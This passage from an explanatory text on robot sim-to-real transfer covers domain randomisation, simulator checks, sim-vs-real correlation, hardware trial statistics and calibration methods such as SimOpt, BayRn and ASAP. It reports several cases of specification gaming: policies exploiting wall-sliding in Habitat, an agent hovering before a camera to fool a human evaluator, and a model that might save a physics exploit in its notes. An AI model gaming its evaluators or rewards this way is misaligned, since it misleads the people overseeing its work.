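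*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared narrow, medium and wide randomisation ranges on a humanoid robot. Policies trained with the medium ranges missed the commanded forward speed by 0.20 metres per second, compared with 0.27 for wide ranges and 0.35 for narrow ones. Sideways speed and turning hardly changed. The medium ranges had been tuned for this robot, so their lower error isn't surprising, but the result does show that ranges can be too narrow as well as too wide.

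*ZEST* (2026) describes athletic robot skills that worked zero-shot, meaning the policy ran on the robot with no further training. Its training varied floor friction, changed masses only slightly, and added sensor noise and random pushes. According to the paper, too much variation can make policies either too conservative or too aggressive.

Despite these warnings, the Rubik's cube policy performed better when trained on wider ranges. This may be because it had memory, so it could adapt to each simulator, and because its ranges widened only when it was already performing well. In a separate experiment, Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies from scratch with fixed ranges, and training took longer when the ranges were wider.

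Other recent results are mixed:

- In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated drone balanced a pole. A policy that trained with masses, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10% scored 643 under varied physics, compared with 440 for a policy that trained with fixed values. Its score during training was slightly lower. The test used the same kind of variation as the training, so it says little about a real drone.
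- *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* tested three walking policies on a real robot on uneven ground. The policy that had trained with varied slopes did well, but so did one that had trained with no randomisation at all. A policy with varied friction and robot properties fell in some trials.
- *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) varied relatively few parameters over wide ranges. Varying the gains of the motors brought no clear benefit and did not improve the success rate on the real bicycle.
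- In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), vision-language-action models did poorly on real robots when their simulated training data had no variation. Varying the camera position and the height of the table helped most, and varying everything together gave the best results. Changing the background in every video frame, not once per run, raised real success by up to about 13%.

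Randomisation seems most useful for properties that differ between the simulator and the robot's surroundings, such as the positions of cameras and tables, which rarely match exactly. A motor gain that the engineer already knows may not need to vary.

Controllers can even learn to exploit random noise. *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (Sofge, Potter and colleagues, 2007) reviews two early findings about noise. John Grefenstette and colleagues found that too much sensor noise was better than too little, because it encouraged more general solutions. But Jakobi and colleagues found that controllers can come to depend on unrealistically high noise. For example, a wheeled robot facing into a corner might escape in simulation only because a false reading makes it turn, while the real robot, with cleaner sensors, would stay in the corner.

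As a remedy, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring first and randomising only what remains uncertain. This is consistent with recent projects that rely mainly on system identification. For example, the friction range that enabled Saturn Lite to walk came from a measurement of its motors. The overview also advises testing the finished policy at the best-estimate settings, which can reveal excessive caution, and at settings left out of training, which can reveal that the policy works only on the simulators it was trained on.

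The combinations of values matter as well as the ranges. Static friction, for example, should be at least as high as sliding friction. The bicycle project describes a standard tool that draws the two values independently and, if the sliding value is higher, lowers it to match the static one. If both have the same range, half of the simulated floors end up with equal values. A policy could learn from these floors that a wheel loses no grip when it starts to slide.

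Tests on the robot can also show what to vary next. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a Unitree G1 moved with ankles that were too stiff, so the researchers added random bumps to the simulated ground. They started training on a flat floor so that the policy could learn the style of the recorded human movements before dealing with the bumps. For real conditions outside any range the engineer anticipated, *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) proposes learning a model of the robot's motion from a limited batch of recordings, then retraining the policy in that model.

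## Checking whether simulated scores predict real ones

Varying the simulator during training makes a policy less dependent on any one error, but its score still comes from a simulator. An engineer can look for faults behind that score with several easy checks on a computer, but has to run the same policies in simulation and on a robot and compare the results to find out whether the simulator ranks them correctly.

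### Checks that need no new robot tests

The time-step test described earlier is more informative with several step sizes, because the results should approach a limit as the step shrinks. If a simulated robot walks 10.8 metres with a 4-millisecond step, 10.4 with 2 milliseconds and 10.2 with 1, the limit is about 10.0. A simulator with a faulty rule can still pass this test.

An energy audit compares the energy a robot gains with the work its motors do. Suppose a 12 kg robot jumps from standing and raises its centre of gravity by half a metre, which takes 12 × 9.81 × 0.5 ≈ 59 joules. If the motors supplied only 20 joules, and the robot has no springs to store energy, the other 39 came from a simulator fault. The audit has to check each time step separately, because friction can remove as much energy over a whole run as a fault adds. It misses exploits that create no energy, such as a grip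 that relies on too much friction. It would also miss box surfing if it counted the seeker's push on itself as motor work, though a momentum check would catch that.

The engineer can also run the finished policy in a second physics engine, but a failure there is hard to interpret. It may come from an exploit, an ordinary difference in friction between the engines, or a mistake in converting the robot's model. Success there doesn't rule out an error that both engines share. A second engine may also be a poor guide for choosing between similar policies, as Khor and Weng found with MuJoCo.

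If recordings of the real robot already exist, the engineer can replay the recorded commands in simulation and compare the motion. Aljalbout and colleagues define the offline replay error over T steps as

error = [ ‖s₁(sim) − s₁(real)‖² + … + ‖s_T(sim) − s_T(real)‖² ] / T

where s₁ is the state after the first step and ‖ ‖ measures the distance between two states. This check covers only the motions in the recordings, and an exploit usually takes the robot somewhere else. Recordings without contact leave collisions untested. *ReVeal* (2026), for instance, describes calibrating a simulated robot on contact-free motion before using it to test policies.

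*R2S-Eval* (2026) explains that a slightly misplaced object changes the moment of contact, so commands that worked on the real robot may fail in simulation. This can happen even in a good simulator. The paper's procedure shifts the object by up to a centimetre along each axis, turns it by a random angle and tries again, for up to eight attempts. This is a reasonable way to produce simulated versions of real recordings, but a success after several tries is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. If each attempt had an independent one-in-four chance of working, at least one of the eight would succeed 90% of the time.

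### Comparing scores in simulation and on a robot

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed judging a simulator by how well it predicts differences between policies. Their measure, the sim-vs-real correlation (SRCC), takes several policies, each with a simulated score s and a real score r:

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[ Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² ]

Here s̄ and r̄ are the average scores, and Σ sums over all the policies. A value of 1 means the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones. A value near 0 means the simulated scores are little help in predicting the real ones, and a negative value means policies with higher simulated scores tend to do worse on the robot.

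Suppose three policies succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in simulation and 50%, 40% and 30% of the time on the robot. The SRCC is 1, even though the simulator overrates every policy by 40 percentage points. A high SRCC therefore helps an engineer choose between policies, but it doesn't show that any of them is good enough to use.

### Sliding along walls in Habitat

A 2019 navigation contest used Habitat, the simulator of building interiors mentioned earlier. Kadian and colleagues tested whether scores under the contest's settings would predict performance on LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. The robot was given the distance and direction to a point and had to reach it. It could turn 30 degrees, move forward 25 centimetres or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal. Each run allowed at most 200 steps and 40 collisions.

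The researchers arranged cardboard obstacles in a room in three layouts and scanned each layout in 3D, so that the simulated robot faced the same obstacles as the real one. They trained nine policies in simulation, one for each combination of three kinds of camera input and three training settings. Each policy then drove five routes in each layout, three times in simulation and three times on the robot, for a total of 810 runs. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, while the 405 simulated runs took less than a minute.

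Under the contest settings, all but one of the policies succeeded nearly every time in simulation. Their success on the robot varied widely, and the SRCC for success was only 0.18. Kadian and colleagues also used success weighted by path length (SPL), which rewards short routes. A failed run scores 0, and a successful run scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, capped at 1. The SRCC for SPL was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of policies came out in opposite orders in simulation and reality.

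One cause was how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that drove into a wall at an angle slid along it, whereas a real LoCoBot stops when its bumper touches something. Policies learned to take shortcuts by driving into obstacles and sliding around them. The scoring increased the advantage because it measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even when that line passed through the wall.

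The computer checks could easily have missed this exploit. Each forward command moved the simulated robot a set distance, so there would have been no motor work for an energy audit to measure. A second simulator might also have allowed sliding, which Kadian and colleagues note was on by default in MINOS and DeepMind Lab and common elsewhere.

They then tested the same nine policies under 22 simulator settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. SRCC was highest with sliding off and no movement error, at 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and the number of reversed pairs fell from 9 to 5. The contest settings also had no movement error, so the whole improvement came from turning off sliding.

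### How strong the Habitat evidence is

Nine policies give only a rough estimate of a correlation. A standard approximation converts the correlation r to ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3) for n policies, and converts both results back to correlations. The 95% interval is −0.55 to 0.75 for the original correlation of 0.18, and 0.41 to 0.97 for the improved one of 0.844. The improvement could still be real even though the intervals overlap, because both correlations use the same policies and robot runs. But the correlation for a new set of policies could be much lower than 0.844.

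Kadian and colleagues also picked the best of 22 settings using the same nine policies on which they reported the result. The winning figure is therefore probably too high, as with the best-looking of 100 gaits. This is less of a concern because there was an independent reason to turn off sliding, which the real robot can't do. Setting movement error to zero is less convincing, because real robots don't move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of these errors may have been wrong. A fairer test would choose the settings with some policies and measure the SRCC on others.

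The SPL scores also complicate the claim that learning to slide harmed the policies:

| Camera input | Sliding in training | Movement error in training | Robot | Simulation, sliding on | Simulation, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Off | Half | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Depth | Off | Full | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Depth | On | None | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Depth estimated from colour | Off | Half | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
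| Depth estimated from colour | Off | Full | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Depth estimated from colour | On | None | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Colour | Off | Half | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Colour | Off | Full | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Colour | On | None | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, but the colour-camera policy trained with sliding scored 0.61 on the robot, while the two trained without it scored 0.33 and 0.44. Across all three kinds of input, the policies trained with sliding averaged 0.61. Those trained without it averaged 0.48 with half the movement error and 0.61 with the full amount. No policy was trained with both sliding and movement error switched off, so these results can't separate their effects.

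There is still evidence that the policies learned to rely on sliding. When the researchers turned sliding off in simulation, the policies trained with it lost an average of 0.20 points, and those trained without it lost 0.13. In a larger set of scanned buildings, the losses were 0.27 and 0.17. Sliding inflated the simulated scores, even for policies that had never trained with it, but the robot results don't show that it ruined the policies.

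### Matching the simulator to the real test

For robot arms and hands, a general benchmark can be misleading if its tasks differ from the real ones. *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations* (Silwal, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) compared five vision networks, which convert camera images into compact descriptions that a policy can use. The study tested each network on four real tasks, for a total of 20 network-task pairs: pushing a cube, reaching a position, picking up a bottle and opening a drawer.

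Scores on CortexBench, an existing collection of simulated tasks, had a correlation of −0.475 with real success. The researchers then built simulated versions of their own four tasks, with similar-looking scenes and the same number of training demonstrations as in the real experiments. They used the last saved version of each policy both in simulation and on the real robot, because picking the best one would have taken too many robot tests. The correlation rose to 0.895, even though they had not carefully calibrated the physics.

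Much of the 0.895 correlation reflects differences between tasks. Reaching a position was easy in both simulation and reality, and pushing a cube was hard in both, which raises the correlation even if the simulator doesn't rank the networks correctly. The correlations for individual tasks, calculated from the published success rates, range from about 0.66 to 0.79. These are rough estimates because each task has only five networks, but they suggest that the simulator was less reliable for choosing a network than 0.895 implies. The negative result for CortexBench has a similar weakness, since some of its tasks used different robots and could have been easier or harder for that reason alone.

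Despite the high correlation, most of the policies trained in simulation failed when Silwal and colleagues ran them on the robots. The real policies in that comparison had learned from real demonstrations. With the vision network VC-1 Base, the simulation-trained policies' success at reaching a position fell from 97% in simulation to zero on the robot, and at picking up a bottle from 80% to zero. Policies for a separate navigation task, trained by reinforcement learning in 800 scanned buildings, transferred much better. The best one succeeded in 9 of 10 real runs, compared with 60% in simulation.

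### Simulated tests of general-purpose policies

The need for reliable simulated tests has grown with vision-language-action models, because a policy meant for many tasks needs testing in many places. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, describe a way to build a matching simulator from video:

1. Film the real scene for two to five minutes and turn the video into a 3D model.
2. Add the robot and digital copies of the objects, and let an ordinary physics engine handle contact.
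3. Train each policy briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes, so that it gets used to the look of simulated images.
4. Run the policy 50 times per task in simulation and compare the result with 20 runs on the real robot.

The average correlation across six scenes was 0.9, and the lowest was 0.81. Scores on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, were almost useless for comparing the same policies, because nearly all of them succeeded 90 to 95% of the time, while their real performance ranged from poor to good. The Habitat success rates had bunched together in the same way. A test that is too easy can't separate good policies from bad ones, even if its physics is accurate.

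Without the extra training in step 3, the correlations were too low to rank the policies. That training also changes the policies, so the simulated test measures a slightly altered copy of each one. When Jain and colleagues combined real motion with simulated images, they found that the images were the main source of error. Their tasks mostly involved rigid objects, and they warn that soft materials and complicated contact remain hard to simulate. They recommend the method for quick estimates during development, not as a full replacement for robot tests.

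Several studies from 2026 also report high correlations, but the figures measure different things. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 for four policies on three tasks at several levels of difficulty. As in the study of vision networks, some of that agreement may arise because hard tasks are hard both in simulation and in reality. X Square Robot's *X2Real* (2026) reports 0.84 for a single model trained only on real data. This suggests the simulator can identify which tasks are hard for that model, but doesn't show whether the simulator can identify the better of two models.

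*DREAM* (2026) compares policies on the same task and reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, each with only three policies. If simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, three policies would still give a correlation of at least 0.98 about 6% of the time. Simulated success rates were lower than the real ones but ranked the policies in the same order. In the largest of these comparisons, *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 across eight policies for a neural-network simulator. Its real scores came from *RoboArena* (2025), a network of evaluators who compare pairs of policies on real robots.

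A correlation also doesn't show how much the real scores of misranked policies differ. Jain and colleagues and *DREAM* therefore use a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it takes the largest gap in real scores between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these gaps across all policies. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 55% of the time on a robot. If the simulator swaps only the last two, the measure is (0 + 5 + 5)/3, or about 3 points. If it reverses the whole order, the measure is (25 + 20 + 25)/3, or about 23 points.

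A high correlation between simulated and real scores may also stop holding if developers optimise their policies for the simulated test. *X2Real* warns that a policy can memorise particular scenes or fixed random seeds, so it uses separate scenes for training and testing. The best policy it tested succeeded 53.9% of the time under conditions like those in training and 34.3% under new ones.

### What a simulation-only score can establish

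*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested several language models on controlling a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, with no matching test on a real robot. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice runs and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 runs, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

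These results are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at controlling this simulated robot under these rules. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor, and every model completed every navigation run. Those four tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes. It succeeded in 21 of the 60 runs of the other six tasks, so its overall success rate of 61% doesn't mean it had a 61% chance at each task.

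The score doesn't measure how often the model would succeed with a real G1. On the conveyor task, for example, a part counts as fitted when it is fully seated and the hand is open. If the physics engine let the part overlap the edge of its slot, the part could slide into place in simulation but jam in reality. New rooms and lighting wouldn't expose this fault, and a model could discover it while practicing and save the trick in its notes. Artificial Analysis could test for the fault by rerunning the successful attempts with a smaller time step or in another physics engine.

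A failure in simulation doesn't prove that a model will fail on real robots, either. No model got any laundry into the simulated washing machine, but GPT-6.2 Astra has handled real cloth. The robotics company XDOF had it control real two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that it succeeded 41.2% of the time on average and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done before in that test. The 61% and 41.2% scores can't be compared directly because the robots and tasks were different.

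The result also depends on how the model controls the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that can already move the robot. A score therefore reflects both the model and its controls, and a real-world test would have to use the same controls.

Similar success rates in simulation and reality can mislead when the two tests differ. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026) ran an object-finding system on a Spot robot in a university building. It succeeded in 30 of 66 trials (45.5%), compared with a published 53.9% in simulated homes. With so few trials, the real rate is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, so there may be no true difference. But the real test used other rooms and more kinds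 of object, and the researchers had changed several settings to make the system work on the robot. The robot found large objects in 75% of trials but never found the microwave, the projector or the whiteboard marker. In two trials, the operator had to stop it as it tried to walk through glass.

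## Testing on the real robot and using what it shows

Even when a simulator ranks policies correctly, engineers have to test the chosen policy on the robot to find out how often it will succeed. These tests are slow, wear out motors and sometimes break the machine, so engineers try to learn as much as possible from each one. Besides evaluating the policy, a test shows where the simulator was wrong, and engineers can use that information to improve the next round of training.

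### Planning a hardware test

The robot needs safety limits before testing begins, because falls that do no damage in simulation can break real hardware. In *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018) evolved gaits directly on a 5.5 kg four-legged robot. They capped its intended speed at 10 metres per minute because steps that were both long and fast could have damaged it. An engineer who adds a limit like this to the robot should also add it to the simulator, so that the policy is trained under the same limit.

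Limits on single movements don't prevent gradual damage. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had Unitree G1 humanoids kick, jump and balance on one foot. The motors overheated quickly, and two robots broke.

The trials should start with the least dangerous conditions. A legged robot can first move its legs while hanging in the air, which reveals a reversed joint or a violent vibration before the robot can fall. Next, it can stand on the floor with a slack rope to catch it, then move slowly before attempting the full task. Gao and colleagues also trained a separate walking policy that took over after each stunt and kept the robot balanced until the next one.

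Before the first scored trial, the engineer should write down what counts as success, how many trials to run, and how to score runs in which a person had to step in. If the number of trials isn't fixed, the engineer may be tempted to stop after a good streak. A policy that succeeds 70% of the time has about a 73% chance of producing five successes in a row somewhere in 20 trials.

Nygaard and colleagues measured each gait by having the robot walk 1.5 metres forward and then back in reverse, with at most 15 seconds for each direction. Averaging the two directions cancelled small differences between the robot's left and right sides. If the robot fell, the program paused until someone had set it upright.

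The researchers then lowered the supply voltage from 14.8 to 12 volts, which cut the motors' speed and torque by about 20%, as a draining battery might. The slowest of five gaits hardly changed, but the fastest dropped from 8.96 to 5.59 metres per minute. Of two other gaits, one slowed from 7.15 to 4.60 metres per minute and the other from 5.54 to 4.54. The faster of these two lost almost its entire lead and was also less stable, so testing only on a full battery could have led to choosing the wrong gait.

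### How many trials are enough

Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, tested two policies on real robot arms. One swung a peg on a soft rope into a hole in 18 of 20 trials, and the other opened a drawer in all 20 of its trials.

If a policy succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 68% to 99%. A policy with a true rate at the lower end would succeed 18 or more times in 2.5% of such tests, and one at the upper end would succeed 18 or fewer times in 2.5% of them.

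A perfect record also doesn't show that a policy never fails. A policy that fails a fraction f of the time has a (1 − f)²⁰ chance of succeeding in all 20 trials. This chance is 5% when f is about 14%, so the drawer policy could fail once in seven attempts and still have a perfect record by luck. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 trials without a failure, and ruling out 1% takes 299.

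These figures assume the trials are independent. Twenty runs on the same floor in one afternoon may share a fault or a favorable condition, so they provide less evidence than 20 runs spread over several days.

Comparing two policies takes even more data. Suppose one policy succeeds in 18 of 20 trials and the other in 14 of 20. If the two were equally good, the 32 successes would split at least this unevenly by chance about 24% of the time.

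The best test score among several policies overestimates that policy's performance on average, on hardware as in simulation. If ten policies each succeed 70% of the time and each gets ten trials, the highest score will average about 90%. Testing the chosen policy again and counting only the new trials removes this error. Nygaard and colleagues retested five of their gaits ten times each on another day. The average speeds were within about 3% of the original single measurements, so a single run was enough to measure speed well on that robot.

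### Learning where the simulator can be trusted

An engineer with only a few real runs can use them to find out which simulated results to believe. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, tested this idea on a small four-legged robot with eight joints. They chose a controller so simple that they could also check the answer by brute force. Each joint followed the rule

angle = 75° × [ ±p₁ − p₂ × sin(2πt − φ) ]

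where t is the time in seconds. The setting p₁ shifts the middle of each leg's swing, in opposite directions for the two diagonal pairs of legs, and p₂ sets the size of the swing. The delay φ makes the lower joint of each leg follow the upper one by a quarter of a cycle. Only p₁ and p₂ could change, and both ranged from 0 to 1. A gait's score was the distance that the robot covered in ten seconds.

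Mouret and colleagues first evolved gaits in simulation alone. The best gait from each of ten runs averaged 1,294 millimetres in simulation but only 411 on the robot. The distances on the robot had a standard deviation of 425 millimetres, so some gaits transferred far better than others. They attribute the gap mainly to the simulated contacts, which reproduced slipping feet poorly, and to the unstable gaits, which magnify small errors.

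The team then ran 5,500 experiments on the robot and another 5,500 in simulation, and mapped the scores from each set. The real runs amount to more than 15 hours of walking. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one was noisier and seemed to have only one important peak. In one corner of the map, gaits scored very well in simulation and very badly on the robot. But the high-scoring regions of the two maps overlapped in one area, where many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres both in simulation and on the robot, and looked much the same in each.

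No team could afford such a map for a more complicated robot, so Mouret and colleagues looked for a way to find the area of agreement with about ten real tests:

1. Evolve 40 gaits at a time in simulation for 200 generations, favouring gaits that score well and that the simulator is likely to predict correctly.
2. Every 20 generations, run one gait on the robot, choosing the one that differs most from the rest.
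3. Measure how far the robot's real path strays from its simulated path.
4. Use these measurements to estimate the mismatch for every untested gait, and carry on evolving.
5. At the end, choose the highest-scoring gait whose estimated mismatch is acceptably small.

To estimate the mismatch in step 4, they described each gait by three facts from its simulated run: the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading. The estimate for an untested gait is a weighted average of the measured mismatches, with the most weight on the most similar gaits. In the simplest version, each weight is one divided by the distance between the two gaits' descriptions. For example, if a gait lies one unit from a tested gait with a mismatch of 10 and three units from one with a mismatch of 50, its estimate is (10 + 50/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 20.

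Estimating the mismatch between simulation and reality can be easier than estimating the score, because a crude rule may be enough. Mouret and colleagues give the example of simulated robots that leap unrealistically when they hit the ground. From a few tests, the method could learn to treat as unreliable any gait that lifts the robot's centre above a certain height, excluding all such collision exploits without repairs to the physics engine.

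Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot*, report that after 11 tests on the robot, the chosen gait covered 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres on the robot. It beat every alternative they tried, including evolving a gait directly on the robot with 20 tests and adjusting a simulation-trained gait with ten further steps on the robot.

But the method missed the best real gait, which covered about 1,500 millimetres. The search may explain part of this shortfall, since the simulated map also contained gaits of about 1,500 millimetres that evolution in simulation usually missed. The rest arises because the method avoids any gait that the simulator predicts badly, including those that work better in reality than in simulation. Nygaard and colleagues criticise such methods for this avoidance, arguing that it may draw the search toward simple behaviour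 that is easy to simulate. The test was also easy, with two settings to choose and many good solutions.

### Feeding real runs back into training

Other methods use real runs to change the simulator, then train the policy again. Examples are SimOpt (Chebotar and colleagues), BayRn (Bayesian Domain Randomization, by Muratore and colleagues) and ASAP (Gao and colleagues). Calibration before training relies on movements an engineer chose, whereas these runs come from the policy itself and so cover the situations it steers the robot into.

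| Method and task | What the real runs change | Real data | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimOpt, peg on a rope | Simulator parameters | 6 runs | Missed the hole at first, then succeeded in 18 of 20 trials |
| SimOpt, drawer | Simulator parameters | 3 runs | Lost its grip at first, then succeeded in 20 of 20 trials |
| BayRn, balancing a pendulum | Ranges of simulator parameters | Scores from 5 to 10 policies to start, then from one more per update | Usually succeeded, and more consistently than with fixed ranges |
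| ASAP, kick | Commands to the simulated ankles | 100 recorded clips | Position error fell from 61.2 to 50.2 mm |
| ASAP, a motion not in the recordings | Commands to the simulated ankles | The same clips | Position error fell from 159 to 112 mm |

SimOpt starts with a policy trained across randomised simulators and runs it three times on the robot. It then runs the same policy in 9,600 simulated copies with different parameters and shifts the parameter distribution toward those that best reproduce the real observations. In the peg task, the peg's position counted 20 times as much as each joint angle. SimOpt limits the size of each shift because the real runs come from the old policy and provide little information about simulators very different from the ones it trained in.

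The method needs only recorded motion from the real robot, not a reward. It takes little robot time but a lot of computing power, and Chebotar and colleagues used 64 graphics processors. They report no success rates for the policies before the updates, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

BayRn needs only one number from each real run, its score. It fits a statistical curve that predicts a policy's real score from the simulator parameter ranges used to train it, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It uses both to choose the next ranges, trains a new policy with them and tests it on the robot. Because BayRn needs only scores, Muratore and colleagues could use it on an arm that swings a ball into a cup, where the robot recorded no observations and so SimOpt could not work.

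However, BayRn uses only a score, so it can't distinguish a policy that learned badly in simulation from one that learned well but did not transfer. Muratore and colleagues saw a different weakness in SimOpt when they tested it on the pendulum. An update sometimes produced extreme simulator parameters, and the policy trained with them was useless. The poor recordings from that policy then spoiled the next update, in a "downward spiral".

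They trained 20 policies with each method and ran each policy five times, 700 real runs in total, so the results don't depend on one lucky training run. On the pendulum, policies trained without randomisation failed completely. The typical policy succeeded with BayRn, with SimOpt and with ordinary randomisation over fixed ranges, so feedback from the real robot mainly made success more consistent on this task.

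ASAP leaves the simulator's parameters alone and learns a correction to the commands:

next state = simulator(state, command + correction)

Gao and colleagues recorded the robot's real movements, replayed the commands in simulation and trained a second network to adjust those commands so that the simulated robot stayed close to the real one. If the simulated motors were too strong, for example, the network would learn to weaken the commands. They then trained the original policy further in the corrected simulator and ran it on the robot without the second network.

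Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 clips. After the two robots broke, Gao and colleagues corrected only the four ankle joints, whose linkage is hard to simulate. More data might not have helped much, since in a test that used a simulator in place of the real world, ten times as many samples reduced the final error by only 0.65%.

The same kind of test showed why they corrected the commands instead of the simulated motion. Correcting the commands cut the error of one-second replays from 80.8 to 37.9 millimetres, while a network that adjusted the motion directly cut it only to 68.1. The original policies had succeeded at all of the hardest movements, but after further training with the motion network, policies succeeded at only two-thirds of them, even though that network had made the simulator match the recordings better.

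None of these methods can repair every physics exploit. SimOpt and BayRn tune settings that the engine already has, and no friction value would stop a player from surfing on a box. Correcting the commands can't stop the engine from throwing overlapping bodies apart, unless a different command avoids the overlap. Runs on the real robot still expose such faults, but an engineer has to fix them.

### Learning on the robot itself

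A team can also let the robot keep learning in the real world, where simulator errors cannot mislead it. Nygaard and colleagues used no simulator. Each of their experiments took 192 tests of up to a minute, or about three hours of robot time, and someone had to help the robot every one to five minutes. So few tests were enough because the search chose only ten numbers, eight for the gait and two for the lengths of the leg segments. A neural network has thousands of weights and would need far more tests.

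Relearning at the lower voltage raised the top speed only slightly, from 5.59 metres per minute for the best older gait at that voltage to just over 6. But the new gaits were about as good as the full-voltage ones at low and moderate speeds.

Training in simulation can make learning on the real robot much faster, even when the resulting policy fails there. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, argue that exploring usually takes less precision than completing a task. If a task requires ten correct actions in a row, with four choices each time, random attempts would succeed about once in a million tries. A policy that reliably touches the right object, even clumsily, soon produces useful data about how the object moves.

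Wagenmaker and colleagues train a set of exploratory policies in simulation, run them on the robot and learn the task from the resulting data. For a restricted class of environments, they prove that this can exponentially reduce the number of real trials needed, compared with transferring the simulated solution directly or exploring at random without a simulator. In a puck-pushing task on a real robot arm, their method succeeded in six out of six trials, while direct transfer succeeded in none. If the two methods were equally likely to succeed, six successes would be split this unevenly only about 0.2% of the time. However, six out of six is still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 61%.

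### When the real measurement is wrong

A hardware test uses real physics, but researchers still have to choose what to measure. The position errors for ASAP are the distances between parts of the robot's body and their target positions in the room. On the new motion, these errors fell by 30%, but the errors measured relative to the robot's own body fell by 14%. On the hardest movements in one simulated test, the correction reduced the error in the room from 148 to 129 millimetres but increased the error relative to the body from 51.6 to 56.5 millimetres. Which policy is better depends on whether the robot has to reach the right place or hold the right pose.

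People who score a test can be fooled as well. DeepMind, the AI company, describes an agent that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which made the human evaluator think it had succeeded. A second camera would have shown that it wasn't grasping the object. In the ball-in-a-cup experiment, an operator typed in the score after each run. Such scores are more reliable if the operator doesn't know which method produced the policy.

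Real physics doesn't correct a misspecified reward either. Vamplew (2004), in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, ran a learning algorithm on board a small Lego robot, which rules out simulator errors but not a badly chosen reward. If such a robot earned reward for every second it spent on a marked path, it could score as well by driving back and forth over one short stretch as by following the path to its end. More hardware trials would only confirm the high score.

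A search can also exploit errors in the measuring equipment. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit on a real chip whose connections software could rewire. The circuit had to output a high voltage for one of two tones and a low voltage for the other, and its score was the difference between its average outputs for the two tones. A circuit that copied its input should have scored zero. But the equipment read one copied tone about 0.7% higher than the other, so evolution got stuck on the copying circuit. Thompson had to calibrate the readings for each tone before the experiment could work.

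The finished circuit separated the tones perfectly, although it had no clock and used only 32 of the 100 available cells. Some of those 32 cells had no wired path to the output, yet fixing them at a constant value made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. A conventional simulation of the circuit's logic would not have included this effect.

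Thompson's circuit evolved under real physics, so it was not a physics exploit, but it had become fitted to the particular conditions in which it evolved. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. This loss was easy to repair, and another 100 generations of evolution in the new position restored perfect performance. The circuit also worked perfectly across the 10-degree range of temperatures that occurred during evolution, but not when the chip was hotter or colder, though Lehman and colleagues retell the case as a circuit that worked only at the laboratory's temperature.

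A robot policy that keeps learning on one machine can likewise become fitted to that machine's worn gears and the laboratory floor. As a remedy, Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. This is domain randomisation with real hardware in place of simulators. Thompson did not promise that it would work, since ten chips could not cover every combination of conditions.

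## Training inside a learned simulator

A neural network trained on recordings of a robot's motion can also replace the physics engine entirely. The network predicts how the robot will move, and the policy is trained on those predictions. This learned simulator can reproduce effects that engineers didn't think to model. But it is reliable only for motion similar to its recordings, and policies tend to move away from that motion as they train.

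### How a network replaces the physics engine

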